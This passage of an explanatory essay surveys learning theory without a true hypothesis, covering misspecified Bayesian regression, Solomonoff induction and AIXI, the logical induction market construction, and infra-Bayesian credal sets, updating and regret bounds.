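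*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) proposes, as a remedy, averaging each hypothesis's probability over many random resamplings of the data. This makes extreme probabilities rarer, but it doesn't make the answer informative. With two equally wrong hypotheses and a lot of data, the averaged probability of either one is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

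Allowing every bias from 1/3 to 2/3 would solve the problem here, since the fair coin would then be included. When no value of a parameter is correct, Bayesian learning usually still settles on the value with the lowest expected log loss. However, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that the stated uncertainty is then unreliable, so a 95% interval need not contain that value 95% of the time. More data generally does not fix this.

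### A regression with the wrong noise

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a much worse failure in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. They simulated data in which each point has 50 inputs and one output. A coin toss decides what kind of point comes next:

- At an "easy" point, the output and all the inputs are exactly zero.
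- At any other point, the inputs are random, and the output is a tenth of the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise.

The learner considers 51 models, which use the first 0 to 50 inputs respectively. In each model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant and noise. The models are wrong only in giving the noise the same variance at every point, when the easy points have no noise. The model with four inputs can still represent the right formula, and no other formula has a lower expected squared error.

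Yet for roughly the first 100 data points, Bayesian learning's expected squared error was about three times the lowest possible. It put most of its weight on models with far more than four inputs, and it underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect it would never recover with an unlimited number. When the noise did have the same variance everywhere, Bayesian learning worked very well with either number of inputs.

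The learner's squared error was poor because it achieved a very low log loss by mixing many complicated models. The mixture predicted the easy points with great confidence, which saved many bits there but made its predictions worse elsewhere. Over the first 100 points or so, its total log loss was lower than that of the best single model. At one stage its lead was so large that, under its own prior, the probability of such a lead was below e⁻³⁰. The regret bound held easily, but it applies to log loss and not to squared error.

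Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, raises each model's probabilities for the data to a power below 1, so the weights shift more slowly. It sets the power from the data and brought the squared error close to the optimum. But they recommend ordinary Bayesian learning to anyone who cares only about log loss. They also admit that they chose the example to cause trouble, and that the effect is smaller if the easy points vary slightly. How often the effect occurs in real data is an open question.

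### What remains of M's guarantees

M would not fail in either example, because both sources are computable and therefore among its hypotheses. M's class also contains the step-by-step average of any two computable hypotheses, such as the fair coin, which is the average of coins with biases 1/3 and 2/3. Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failures they studied to classes that lack such averages.

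M keeps its regret bound even if the source is noncomputable. Demski and Garrabrant, like Yudkowsky, therefore treat M's hypotheses as forecasting methods. They suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and the weights as measures of trust in them. But the weights then reflect how well each method has worked, not the probability that it describes the world correctly.

The digits of Ω illustrate the difference. M assigns any initial string of these digits at most some constant c times the probability that a fair coin does, so a fair-coin hypothesis with prior weight w always has a posterior weight of at least w/c. M therefore never rejects that hypothesis, however many digits it is given, even though the digits are completely determined.

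When a coin's bias is noncomputable, every hypothesis that names a particular computable bias loses a fixed number of bits per toss on average compared with the truth, while M's total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of tosses. The posterior weight of each such hypothesis therefore shrinks to zero. M still predicts the tosses well, even though its posterior weight never concentrates on a single value for the bias.

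Demski and Garrabrant warn that a Bayesian whose hypotheses do not include the true one may have beliefs that oscillate forever and probabilities that do not match frequencies. Estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may also be wrong, so low log loss is not enough for a scientist who wants to know what the world is like.

### Good predictions and bad decisions

An agent that has to act also needs more than a regret bound, because regret bounds count errors in bits, which may have little to do with how much harm the errors do. Suppose someone gives a mushroom a 0.1% chance of being deadly, eats it and dies. The error counts as only about 10 bits, so a regret bound of 500 bits would allow about 50 errors of this size, although even one is too many if the harm is irreversible.

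The bound also covers only what the agent observes. Someone who wrongly believes that a bridge is unsafe will never cross it and never find out, though their forecasts of what they do observe can be perfect. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar trap for agents that reason about their own choices. If a faulty argument makes an action look bad, the agent avoids it and gets no evidence against the argument.

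These problems can arise even if the true world is among the hypotheses, as they do for the players who never leave their routine for fear of disaster. But the existing guarantees for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. If the environment is drawn from AIXI's own prior, AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward almost by definition. A version that uses Thompson sampling eventually does well in any environment that a Turing machine with random bits could produce. Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether AIXI performs well without such assumptions. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers usually assume, without proof, that AIXI fails when it is part of its environment. The paper proves both positive and negative results for one variant.

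*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an online essay, uses a betting game to show how a missing hypothesis can directly cause losses. The game has two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is yes with probability one half. Omega, who knows both answers and can predict what Bob will say to each question, chooses one to ask. Bob can refuse to bet. If he bets, he wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong.

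Bob assumes that Omega's choice does not depend on what he would say, so he expects to gain 5 cents per round. But he would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he will get wrong. Bob therefore loses 47.5 cents per round on average. If all his hypotheses include this assumption, he will keep it however many rounds he loses.

### Approximations on a limited budget

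Even if no useful model is exactly true, a rich enough class of hypotheses sometimes contains a good approximation. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers a forecaster who uses Laplace's rule on a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. The forecasts approach one half, which is the best that any hypothesis with a fixed bias can do.

Suppose the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each run, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, which will not appear in the next run. By then its loss has averaged about 0.92 bits per toss, hardly better than always predicting one half. M would learn the pattern quickly, because a short program produces it.

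A richer class therefore helps, but it takes more computation to use. There are about 10¹⁵ programs of 50 bits, and a reasoner that tried all of them would still miss some simple sources. Suppose the data come from a cryptographic pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed. The program that produces them is short and fast, so M would soon predict almost every digit. But a reasoner with realistic computing power would have to find the seed among about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. If the generator is secure, the best forecast it can feasibly make for each digit is still one half, and no slightly larger class contains a better approximation. A bigger computer would not necessarily be enough either. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a setting in which being part of the environment constrains an agent whatever its capacity.

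A commenter on the online essay objects that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis without being able to compute its predictions. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and gives either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group in which no two are connected. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can find out which function it is by asking about a network of ten points that are all connected to each other, because the first function gives 10 and the second gives 1.

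The reply in the comments is that such cases are contrived. It seems extremely implausible that a class could be broad enough to contain an exact description of our universe and still be feasible to specify and learn. A more basic limitation of the example is that a learner who has identified the function still cannot predict its value for a large network, just as Emmy might know the laws of physics but not what they imply.

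### What a replacement must provide

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Kosoy, suggests assuming less about the world. The environment as a whole may be too complex to compute, but some of its properties may be easy to compute, such as every other bit being 0. A good learner should be able to find and use these properties even if it can't predict the rest.

Few theorems offer anything like this for agents that act. For Bayesians who only observe, the best result Diffractor and Kosoy found is by the statistician Cosma Shalizi. Even that result assumes that the source is ergodic, which roughly means that its long-run statistics settle down. Kosoy objects that in the real world everything interesting happens before the statistics settle.

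M's regret bound holds without any assumption about the source, but no program can compute M. A replacement must be computable and have a guarantee that holds even when none of its hypotheses is true. If the replacement is used to choose actions, the guarantee must also cover the results of those actions, including when other agents can predict the actions. Logical induction is a computable method for forming beliefs, and infra-Bayesianism aims to provide guarantees for decisions.

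## Logical induction

A reasoner like Emmy might know the exact laws of physics and still be unsure what they imply. Uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the program's output because we haven't seen its input, in which case we need to look at the computer to find out. But if the program calculates a distant digit of π, we may be unsure only because we haven't done the calculation, and we can settle the question by thinking.

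Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Its laws require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement then implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain about the digit. Probabilities that obey all such constraints are called coherent. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that coherent probabilities must assign probability 1 to the output of every computation that finishes.

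A traditional argument for coherence is that if your probabilities are incoherent, a bookmaker can sell you a Dutch book, a set of bets on which you are certain to lose. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that you don't can also sell you a Dutch book, so you would have to know every logical fact to avoid them all. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can keep winning against you.

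### A market in sentences

A logical inductor gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises the probabilities every day. The language might be that of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The probability of a sentence φ on day n, Pₙ(φ), is the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The definition also uses these terms:

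- The deductive process is a program that publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader is a program that produces an order to buy or sell shares each day. Its running time on day n must stay below some polynomial in n, such as n³. The size of an order can depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.
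- A plausible world is an assignment of true or false to all sentences that agrees with the theorems so far and with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not".

A trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares, and that value can differ from one plausible world to another. A trader exploits the market if its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit over all days and all plausible worlds. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader exploits them.

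Traders can profit even from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

### A theorem for 40 cents

Suppose a fast program writes out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, but the proof of φₙ appears only on day 2ⁿ. Suppose also that each φₙ costs 40 cents on day n.

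A trader can buy one share of φ₁ and wait for the proof, which makes the share worth $1 in every plausible world. It then buys one share of that day's sentence, waits again, and so on. Each purchase risks 40 cents and gains 60, so the trader's net worth never falls below −40 cents and grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep these prices.

The same strategy works if the price of φₙ on day n is infinitely often below 99 cents, or any other fixed price under $1. In a logical inductor, Pₙ(φₙ) must therefore approach 1, even though the proof of φₙ does not appear until day 2ⁿ.

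The trader has to wait for each proof because of the limit on losses. If it bought a share every day, after 1,000 days it would have spent $400, and only nine of its shares would have published proofs. The other 991 could be worthless in some plausible world, where its net worth would be −$391. That figure would keep falling, so the trader would not count as exploiting the market, even though every share eventually pays.

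Waiting makes the trader earn money extremely slowly. It buys on days 1, 2, 4 and 16, and the fourth share pays on day 65,536. By then it has gained $2.40, and its next share doesn't pay until day 2^65,536.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices for any deductive process. Their algorithm has four parts:

1. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that does not produce a valid order within its limit makes no trade that day. The list therefore includes every permitted trader, and nobody has to work out which programs are fast.
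2. It makes a copy of each trader for every budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could take its net worth below −b in a plausible world.
3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, the trading firm. The copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b).
4. It searches for prices at which the firm's trades on day n can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

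The search in part 4 succeeds because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, but keeps every price between 0 and 1. Since the firm's orders vary continuously with prices, the rule must leave some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either does not trade a sentence, buys it for $1 or sells it for nothing, so it cannot gain. For example, if the firm would buy 0.7 − p shares at price p, the rule settles on 0.7, where the firm buys nothing. If it would buy one share at any price, the rule settles on 1. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to these unchanged prices.

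The firm can never gain more than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar in total. Because of the budgets and weights, the losing copies can cost it at most $2. If the copy of trader k with budget b gains G dollars, then

2^(−k−b) · G − 2 ≤ 1, so G ≤ 3 · 2^(k+b).

So no trader's gains can grow without limit while its losses stay limited. The argument is similar to the one for Solomonoff's predictor, M, in which a hypothesis with a fixed share of the mixture can beat M by at most a fixed amount.

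Without continuity, there might be no suitable prices. Let χ be the sentence "χ costs less than 50 cents today". A trader that bought χ below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would trade at every price. Reflective oracles avoid a similar contradiction by answering at random.

### Properties of the prices

Most theorems about logical inductors are proved by showing that if the prices lacked some property, an efficient trader could exploit them. For example, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high without knowing what the sentence means.

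The limiting prices, P∞, are coherent and give every theorem probability 1. *Market Logic I*, a LessWrong post, points out that the prices obey the laws of probability only because the method assumes classical logic by letting traders bet on every combination of sentences formed with "and", "or" and "not".

The prices reflect patterns before the proofs arrive, which matters more than coherence in the limit. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. PA can still prove it for each particular input n, with a proof that traces the program's run, however long that is. The price on day n of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1 as n grows. The prices of the three possible outputs also add up to nearly 1, even if nobody can yet tell which is right.

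If the truth of a series of statements looks random to every efficient trader, the prices approach the fraction of the statements that are true. For example, some digits of π are so far along that no trader can calculate them in time. If no efficient method can predict them, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

The prices are also calibrated in a limited sense. Among sentences priced at about 80 cents, the proportion that are true approaches 80%, if it converges. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where it does not. They group sentences into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of π. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but each new cluster is far larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the overall proportion of true sentences never stops swinging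 up and down.

Other theorems relate the inductor's current prices to its future ones. Today's price of a sentence is approximately today's expectation of its price on any later day, since otherwise a trader could profit from the predictable change. Today's probability of the sentence, conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, is at least about 95%.

These theorems allow for paradoxical sentences. If χₙ is "χₙ costs less than 50 cents on day n", its price on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows, and no efficient trader can profit from guessing whether it is above or below that. Such sentences are a version of the sequence that Putnam used to defeat any computable predictor. The inductor loses about one bit on each of them. Someone who calculated the prices exactly could predict every χₙ, but the criterion protects only against efficient traders whose orders vary continuously with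 the prices.

### Traders instead of hypotheses

None of these results assumes realizability, because the guarantee is relative to a class of computable traders, and no trader has to describe the world correctly.

M's regret bound also holds without a true hypothesis, but each of M's hypotheses must assign probabilities to the whole record. A trader can act on a single pattern and ignore the rest. If φ and "not φ" together cost 80 cents, a trader can buy both and gain 20 cents without assigning φ a probability.

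This helps with the problem of the two wrong coins. Suppose a series of unpredictable digits, half of them even, replaces the fair coin. The Bayesian's forecasts keep returning to nearly 2/3. If they were prices, a trader could sell "even" whenever it cost more than 60 cents and gain at least 10 cents per share on average. A logical inductor's prices therefore approach 50 cents, and no trader has to propose that half the digits are even.

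The guarantee covers only patterns that an efficient trader can exploit. If finding a pattern takes exponential time, the prices may never reflect it.

### Dominating the universal mixture

Garrabrant and colleagues also compare logical inductors with M, the universal semimeasure. They add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, with no axioms about them, and treat each as one bit of a record. P∞(01) is then the limiting price of "not b₁, and b₂". They prove that for some positive constant C,

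P∞(x) > C · M(x) for every string x.

P∞ therefore dominates M and every computable measure, and its total log loss exceeds M's by at most a constant on any record.

The dominance is strict, because M does not dominate P∞. For any factor, however large, P∞ gives some string more than that many times the probability that M does. This is because P∞ gives a positive probability to the b's spelling out a complete and consistent set of answers to all arithmetical questions, in agreement with PA, while M gives this outcome probability zero. If M gave it a positive probability, a program could work out such a set by approximating M from below and following the majority of its probability, but no program can produce one.

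A logical inductor is still not a computable replacement for M. P∞ is only limit computable, and by Hutter's result it cannot dominate all limit-computable measures. The prices on each day are computable, so by Putnam's argument they cannot match M on every computable sequence.

If physics is noncomputable, an inductor might receive observations that no program could generate. The results about daily prices do not cover this case, because the definition requires a program to publish the theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that an inductor could learn from a webcam and from mathematical proofs at the same time, but they leave the details to later work.

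### Halting claims and the aliens' box

A logical inductor can assign reasonable probabilities to claims about whether programs halt, even though it cannot solve the halting problem. Suppose a fast program writes out a list of other programs, which may be very slow.

- If they all halt, the price of "program n halts" on day n approaches 1.
- If PA can prove of each one that it runs forever, this price approaches 0.
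- If they all run forever but PA cannot prove it, the limiting price of "program n halts" stays above zero. But the price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" on day n approaches 0 for every computable function f, however fast it grows.

The price stays above zero in the last case because the axioms of PA also fit worlds with extra "nonstandard" numbers, larger than every ordinary whole number. In some of these worlds the program halts after a nonstandard number of steps, and no theorem of PA rules these worlds out.

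In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that someone's probability for a true generalization should approach 1 as they see more and more instances of it. A condition of this kind would make the price fall to zero as the program runs for longer and longer. But according to Garrabrant and colleagues, no computable method can satisfy this condition and also be coherent in the limit.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) describes a similar conflict. It shows that various natural ways of assigning probabilities to sentences that include arithmetic lead to probabilities that no arithmetical formula can define. Weakening the requirements in the most natural way makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

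Unlike M, a logical inductor can give a positive probability to the aliens' box always being right. If we add a symbol B to the language, where B(n) means that the box's answer is that program n halts, we can express this claim as the ordinary sentence "for every n, B(n) if and only if program n halts". PA has no axioms about B and cannot disprove this sentence, so the sentence's limiting price is above zero. Like a person who doesn't know the right answers, the inductor spreads this probability over several possible sets of answers.

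The box could then also affect the probabilities the inductor assigns to mathematical statements. Suppose the box outputs that a program never halts, and PA cannot settle the question. Given that the box is always right, the limiting probability that the program halts is zero.

### Running time, rates and decisions

The algorithm is far too slow to use. To test one list of prices, it has to consider every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades. With 100 sentences there can be about 10³⁰ combinations, and it may have to test an enormous number of price lists each day. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that the algorithm should be compared with Solomonoff's theory, which is not computable, rather than with practical methods. Allowing only traders that run in linear time would make the inductor faster but weaken its guarantees.

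A more serious limitation is that the guarantees are asymptotic. A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if someone replaced all its prices with zeros on any finite number of days, so the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day.

Part of this problem is unavoidable, because no program can calculate, for every sentence and every threshold below $1, a day after which the sentence's price would always be above the threshold if the sentence were a theorem. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any sentence is a theorem of PA, which no program can do. One would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a threshold that the price failed to exceed at some point after the calculated day. One of the searches would always succeed, because the limiting price of a sentence that is not a theorem is below $1.

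This argument does not rule out rates for particular patterns. The bound on G limits how often a trader can profit, but not how many days that takes. If the patient trader from the 40-cent example is number 20 on the list, a copy with a budget of $1 can gain at most about $6.3 million, which would take about 10 million successful purchases. It makes only four in the first 65,536 days. A cleverer trader could correct the prices sooner, but the theorem does not limit how long the correction takes.

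Kusum obtains explicit bounds for the predictor ξ, which uses a reflective oracle. The bounds apply to any forecasting rule that a program can compute from ξ's own forecasts, which the rule can use as a trader uses market prices. On every sequence, such a rule can beat ξ by at most the length of its program in bits, plus a constant. However, ξ is not computable, and it predicts bits rather than assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences.

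Logical induction also has no theory of decisions. A user who urgently needs to know about one sentence cannot make the algorithm prioritize it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses logical induction in connection with programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. A version with limited time either finds a proof or does not. A logical inductor could give the other program's cooperation a probability, but such probabilities do not determine what a program should do.

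An agent that runs a fixed program also has to consider what would happen if it chose an action that the program will not choose. Assuming that it chooses this action contradicts a theorem about the program, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear how well logical inductors answer such questions.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives an account of decisions in which agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and choose the action with the best expected outcome conditional on taking it. But its convergence guarantees require the true universe to be among the agents' hypotheses, an assumption logical induction does not need.

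## Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making in which each hypothesis is a set of probability laws instead of a single law. The true law only has to belong to one of these sets, so a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, introduced the theory in 2020. It grew out of Kosoy's work on forecasting, but it also covers decisions, which logical induction does not.

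### Forecasting with sets of laws

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability laws, that is, one that contains every mixture of its members. One example is the set of all laws under which every even-numbered bit is certain to be 0. Another involves a faulty sensor that displays 0, 1 or 2, and 30% of the time picks one of these at random. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring. The set of all laws with this property covers every process one could observe through the sensor.

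Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, subject to a technical condition, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge with probability 1 to every model on the list that contains the true law. This holds even if the true law is noncomputable or an adversary chooses it in response to the forecasts.

The proof uses a betting market similar to the one in logical induction. Each model has gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true and the forecasts violate it. Each gambler can win only a limited amount, so the forecasts cannot keep violating a true model. The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes, but Kusum has since bounded the errors of a predictor with a reflective oracle for a narrower class of models.

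### Betting on even and odd bits

Suppose an agent knows that every even-numbered bit is 0 and knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits. Before each bit, it can bet $1 at even odds on either value, or pass. At an even position, a bet on 0 wins under every law in the set, so the agent makes that bet. At an odd position, each bet loses under some law in the set, so the agent passes. After 1,000 bits it has won $500, whatever the odd bits were.

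A Bayesian agent also needs probabilities for the odd bits. If it assigns a 60% probability to a 1, it will bet on 1. An adversary who can predict these bets can make the agent lose all 500, which would cancel its winnings from the even bits.

Infra-Bayesianism represents this kind of uncertainty with credal sets. A credal set is a nonempty, convex, closed set of probability distributions, where closed means that it contains the limit of every converging sequence of its members. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) credits the term to Isaac Levi and a general theory of such sets to Peter Walley.

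The value of a payoff f under a credal set Ψ is its worst-case expectation,

E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], taken over all μ in Ψ.

The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, a rule called maximin. Suppose an urn contains 100 red and black balls, of which at most 25 are red. A ticket that pays $1 if a random ball is black has a worst-case value of 75 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it is red has a worst-case value of zero. The two tickets together are worth $1, because one of them always pays. Worst-case values therefore do not add up as ordinary expectations do.

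This rule also protects Bob in his betting game with Omega, who chooses which of two questions to ask. Bob could use the set of all laws under which the two answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, with no restriction on how Omega chooses. In the worst case, whenever Bob would get at least one question wrong, Omega asks him one that he would get wrong. Bob would then lose money on average by betting, so he refuses to bet.

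### Updating on an observation

A Bayesian updates by discarding whatever contradicts an observation and rescaling the remaining probabilities. Doing this separately to each law in a credal set can make an agent abandon a good plan. Diffractor and Kosoy illustrate this with an agent that sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them:

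- In COPY, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it says what the coin shows, and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 after tails, whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Before the toss, the four possible plans have these expected rewards:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
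| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. If it lands heads, naive updating keeps both environments, because each gave this result a probability of one half. Saying "heads" would now earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent has no reason to follow its plan. But if it says "heads", it reduces the guaranteed value of the whole plan from 0.5 to 0.25.

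Randomizing does not solve the problem. The best randomized plan is to say "heads" a quarter of the time after heads and always say "tails" after tails, but an agent that updates naively would say "heads" half the time after heads.

The solution is for the agent to remember how much expected reward came from the branch that did not occur. In COPY, the agent would have said "tails" after tails and received 1, which contributes 0.5 to its expected reward. In REVERSE HEADS, that branch contributes 0.25. After heads, saying "tails" is therefore worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is again 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent keeps to its plan and says "tails".

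An updated law thus has two parts, which together form an a-measure. One is a measure m, whose total may be less than 1 because the agent has not rescaled it. The other is a number b, the expected reward from the branches that did not occur. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of a-measures that meets a few technical conditions. Its value for a payoff f is the lowest m(f) + b in the set. A credal set is the special case in which every m has a total of 1 and every b is zero. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies the offset b as the difference between infra-Bayesianism and a direct application of credal sets.

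The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993. Under this rule, an agent's updated beliefs depend on its goals and on what it would have done in the other branches, whereas a Bayesian's depend only on the prior and the evidence.

### Agents that others can predict

Maximin can also handle environments that contain a predictor of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1 million in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take both.

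Diffractor and Kosoy represent Newcomb's problem by two environments, each with a fixed prediction, and give an agent that acts against the prediction an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. An agent that takes only the closed box gets $1 million if that was the prediction and Nirvana otherwise, so its worst case is $1 million. An agent that takes both boxes gets $1,000 or Nirvana, so its worst case is $1,000. The worst case is always an environment with a correct prediction, and an agent that chooses the action with the best worst case takes only the closed box.

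With an infinite reward, this method works only for deterministic policies. To randomize, the agent has to use a device in the environment, which other agents might be able to predict or influence. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an online introduction, applies the theory to repeated versions of Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles.

### Learning which hypotheses are true

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that takes an action in each round, observes a result and receives a reward. A model M assigns a credal set of results to each action. In every round, nature can choose any distribution in the set for the agent's action, and the choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Let V(M) be the highest expected reward that any single action guarantees under M. The regret after T rounds is

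T · V(M) − the expected total reward.

If regret grows more slowly than T for every model in the class, the agent's average reward eventually matches or exceeds the best guarantee of any true model. For example, if one true model guarantees 0.6 from one action and another guarantees 0.7 from a different action, the average reward must approach at least 0.7. It can be higher if nature does not choose the worst distributions. Comparing the agent with the best policy in hindsight would be a stricter standard, but for some tasks regret would then have to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

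*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an online essay from 2023, shows why ordinary guarantees may not hold outside the agent's hypotheses. In its example, one action is better than another whatever the agent observes. The agent considers only hypotheses under which the chances of each observation depend on the current action alone. A policy could choose the worse action while the observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switch permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. Every hypothesis implies that the pattern will soon break, so the policy has low regret under all of them. But in a world where the observations always alternate, it chooses the worse action forever.

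Adding the hypothesis that the observations can be anything rules this policy out. That hypothesis is true of the alternating world, and under it the policy earns less reward at every step than the better action.

The essay concluded that the general guarantees then available for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak". Researchers have since proved stronger ones for particular kinds of problem. These newer guarantees all exclude traps, which are mistakes that the agent can never undo. Neither ordinary nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good solution for traps.

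*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) covers bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. For hypotheses that place linear constraints on the results of each arm, it shows that regret, the agent's total shortfall, grows at most like √T over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the bound on the average shortfall per round is ten times smaller after 10,000 rounds than after 100. The regret bound is also proportional to Z², where Z is the dimension of the hypothesis class, and Appel and Kosoy reduced this to Z. Both bounds become useless if the constraints are nearly tangent to the boundary of the possible distributions, because a tiny error in the constraints then greatly changes which distributions they allow.

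Appel and Kosoy also consider tasks divided into T episodes of H steps, with S possible states and A possible actions. After each action, nature chooses how to continue from a credal set. Their regret bound, leaving out logarithmic factors, is

H · √(S³AT),

under a condition on the size of the rewards. An earlier bound, which did not need this condition, was H² · (SAT²)^(1/3). To reduce the average regret per episode tenfold, the new bound requires 100 times as many episodes and the old one 1,000 times as many.

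Their estimation method is another betting market, with a bettor for each model and a pessimistic bettor that profits if the forecasts overstate rewards. The pessimistic bettor is necessary because a true model may give only a lower bound on an arm's reward, such as 0.7. If the arm always pays 0.8, forecasts of 0.9 are consistent with the model but too high.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for these tasks is not computationally efficient, but Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for some linear bandits. In their problem, the arms are points in one ball and the results are points in another. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations relating the arm to the average result. The equations must again not be close to tangency.

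In a simplified version of the method, the learner plays one arm for a block of rounds and averages the results to reduce noise. It keeps an ellipsoid of possible average results, which starts small and grows only when an average falls outside it. In each block, the learner plays the arm with the best worst case among these possibilities. Since the ellipsoid is too small at first, the worst-case estimates are optimistic, and a result worse than estimated provides new information.

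This version has a regret of about T^(2/3), and a refined version achieves about √T. Ignoring other factors, these are 10,000 and 1,000 after a million rounds. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, which were already known to have this limit. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

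### Worlds that no program can compute

The laws in a credal set do not have to be computable, because an agent only needs a usable description of the set. "Every even bit is 0" is a short description, although almost all the laws that fit it are noncomputable. If a record alternates between the digits of Ω and 0s, the betting agent still wins $500 in every 1,000 bits.

Appel and Kosoy's method of estimation is computable when there are finitely many possible observations and finitely many models. An ordinary computer could therefore use it in a world that no program can simulate, as long as one of the models is true.

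Sets can also cover a coin whose bias c is noncomputable. For example, one hypothesis could be that the probability of heads is always between 0.61 and 0.62. Only countably many such intervals have fractions as endpoints, so Kosoy's forecaster can consider them all. Its forecasts converge to every interval that contains c, and therefore to c itself. This argument works for every bias, whereas the earlier argument about M works only for almost every bias.

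But infra-Bayesianism does not make every noncomputable record predictable. The digits of Ω are still as unpredictable as coin flips for any computable rule, so the agent in the betting game can do no better than decline to bet on them.

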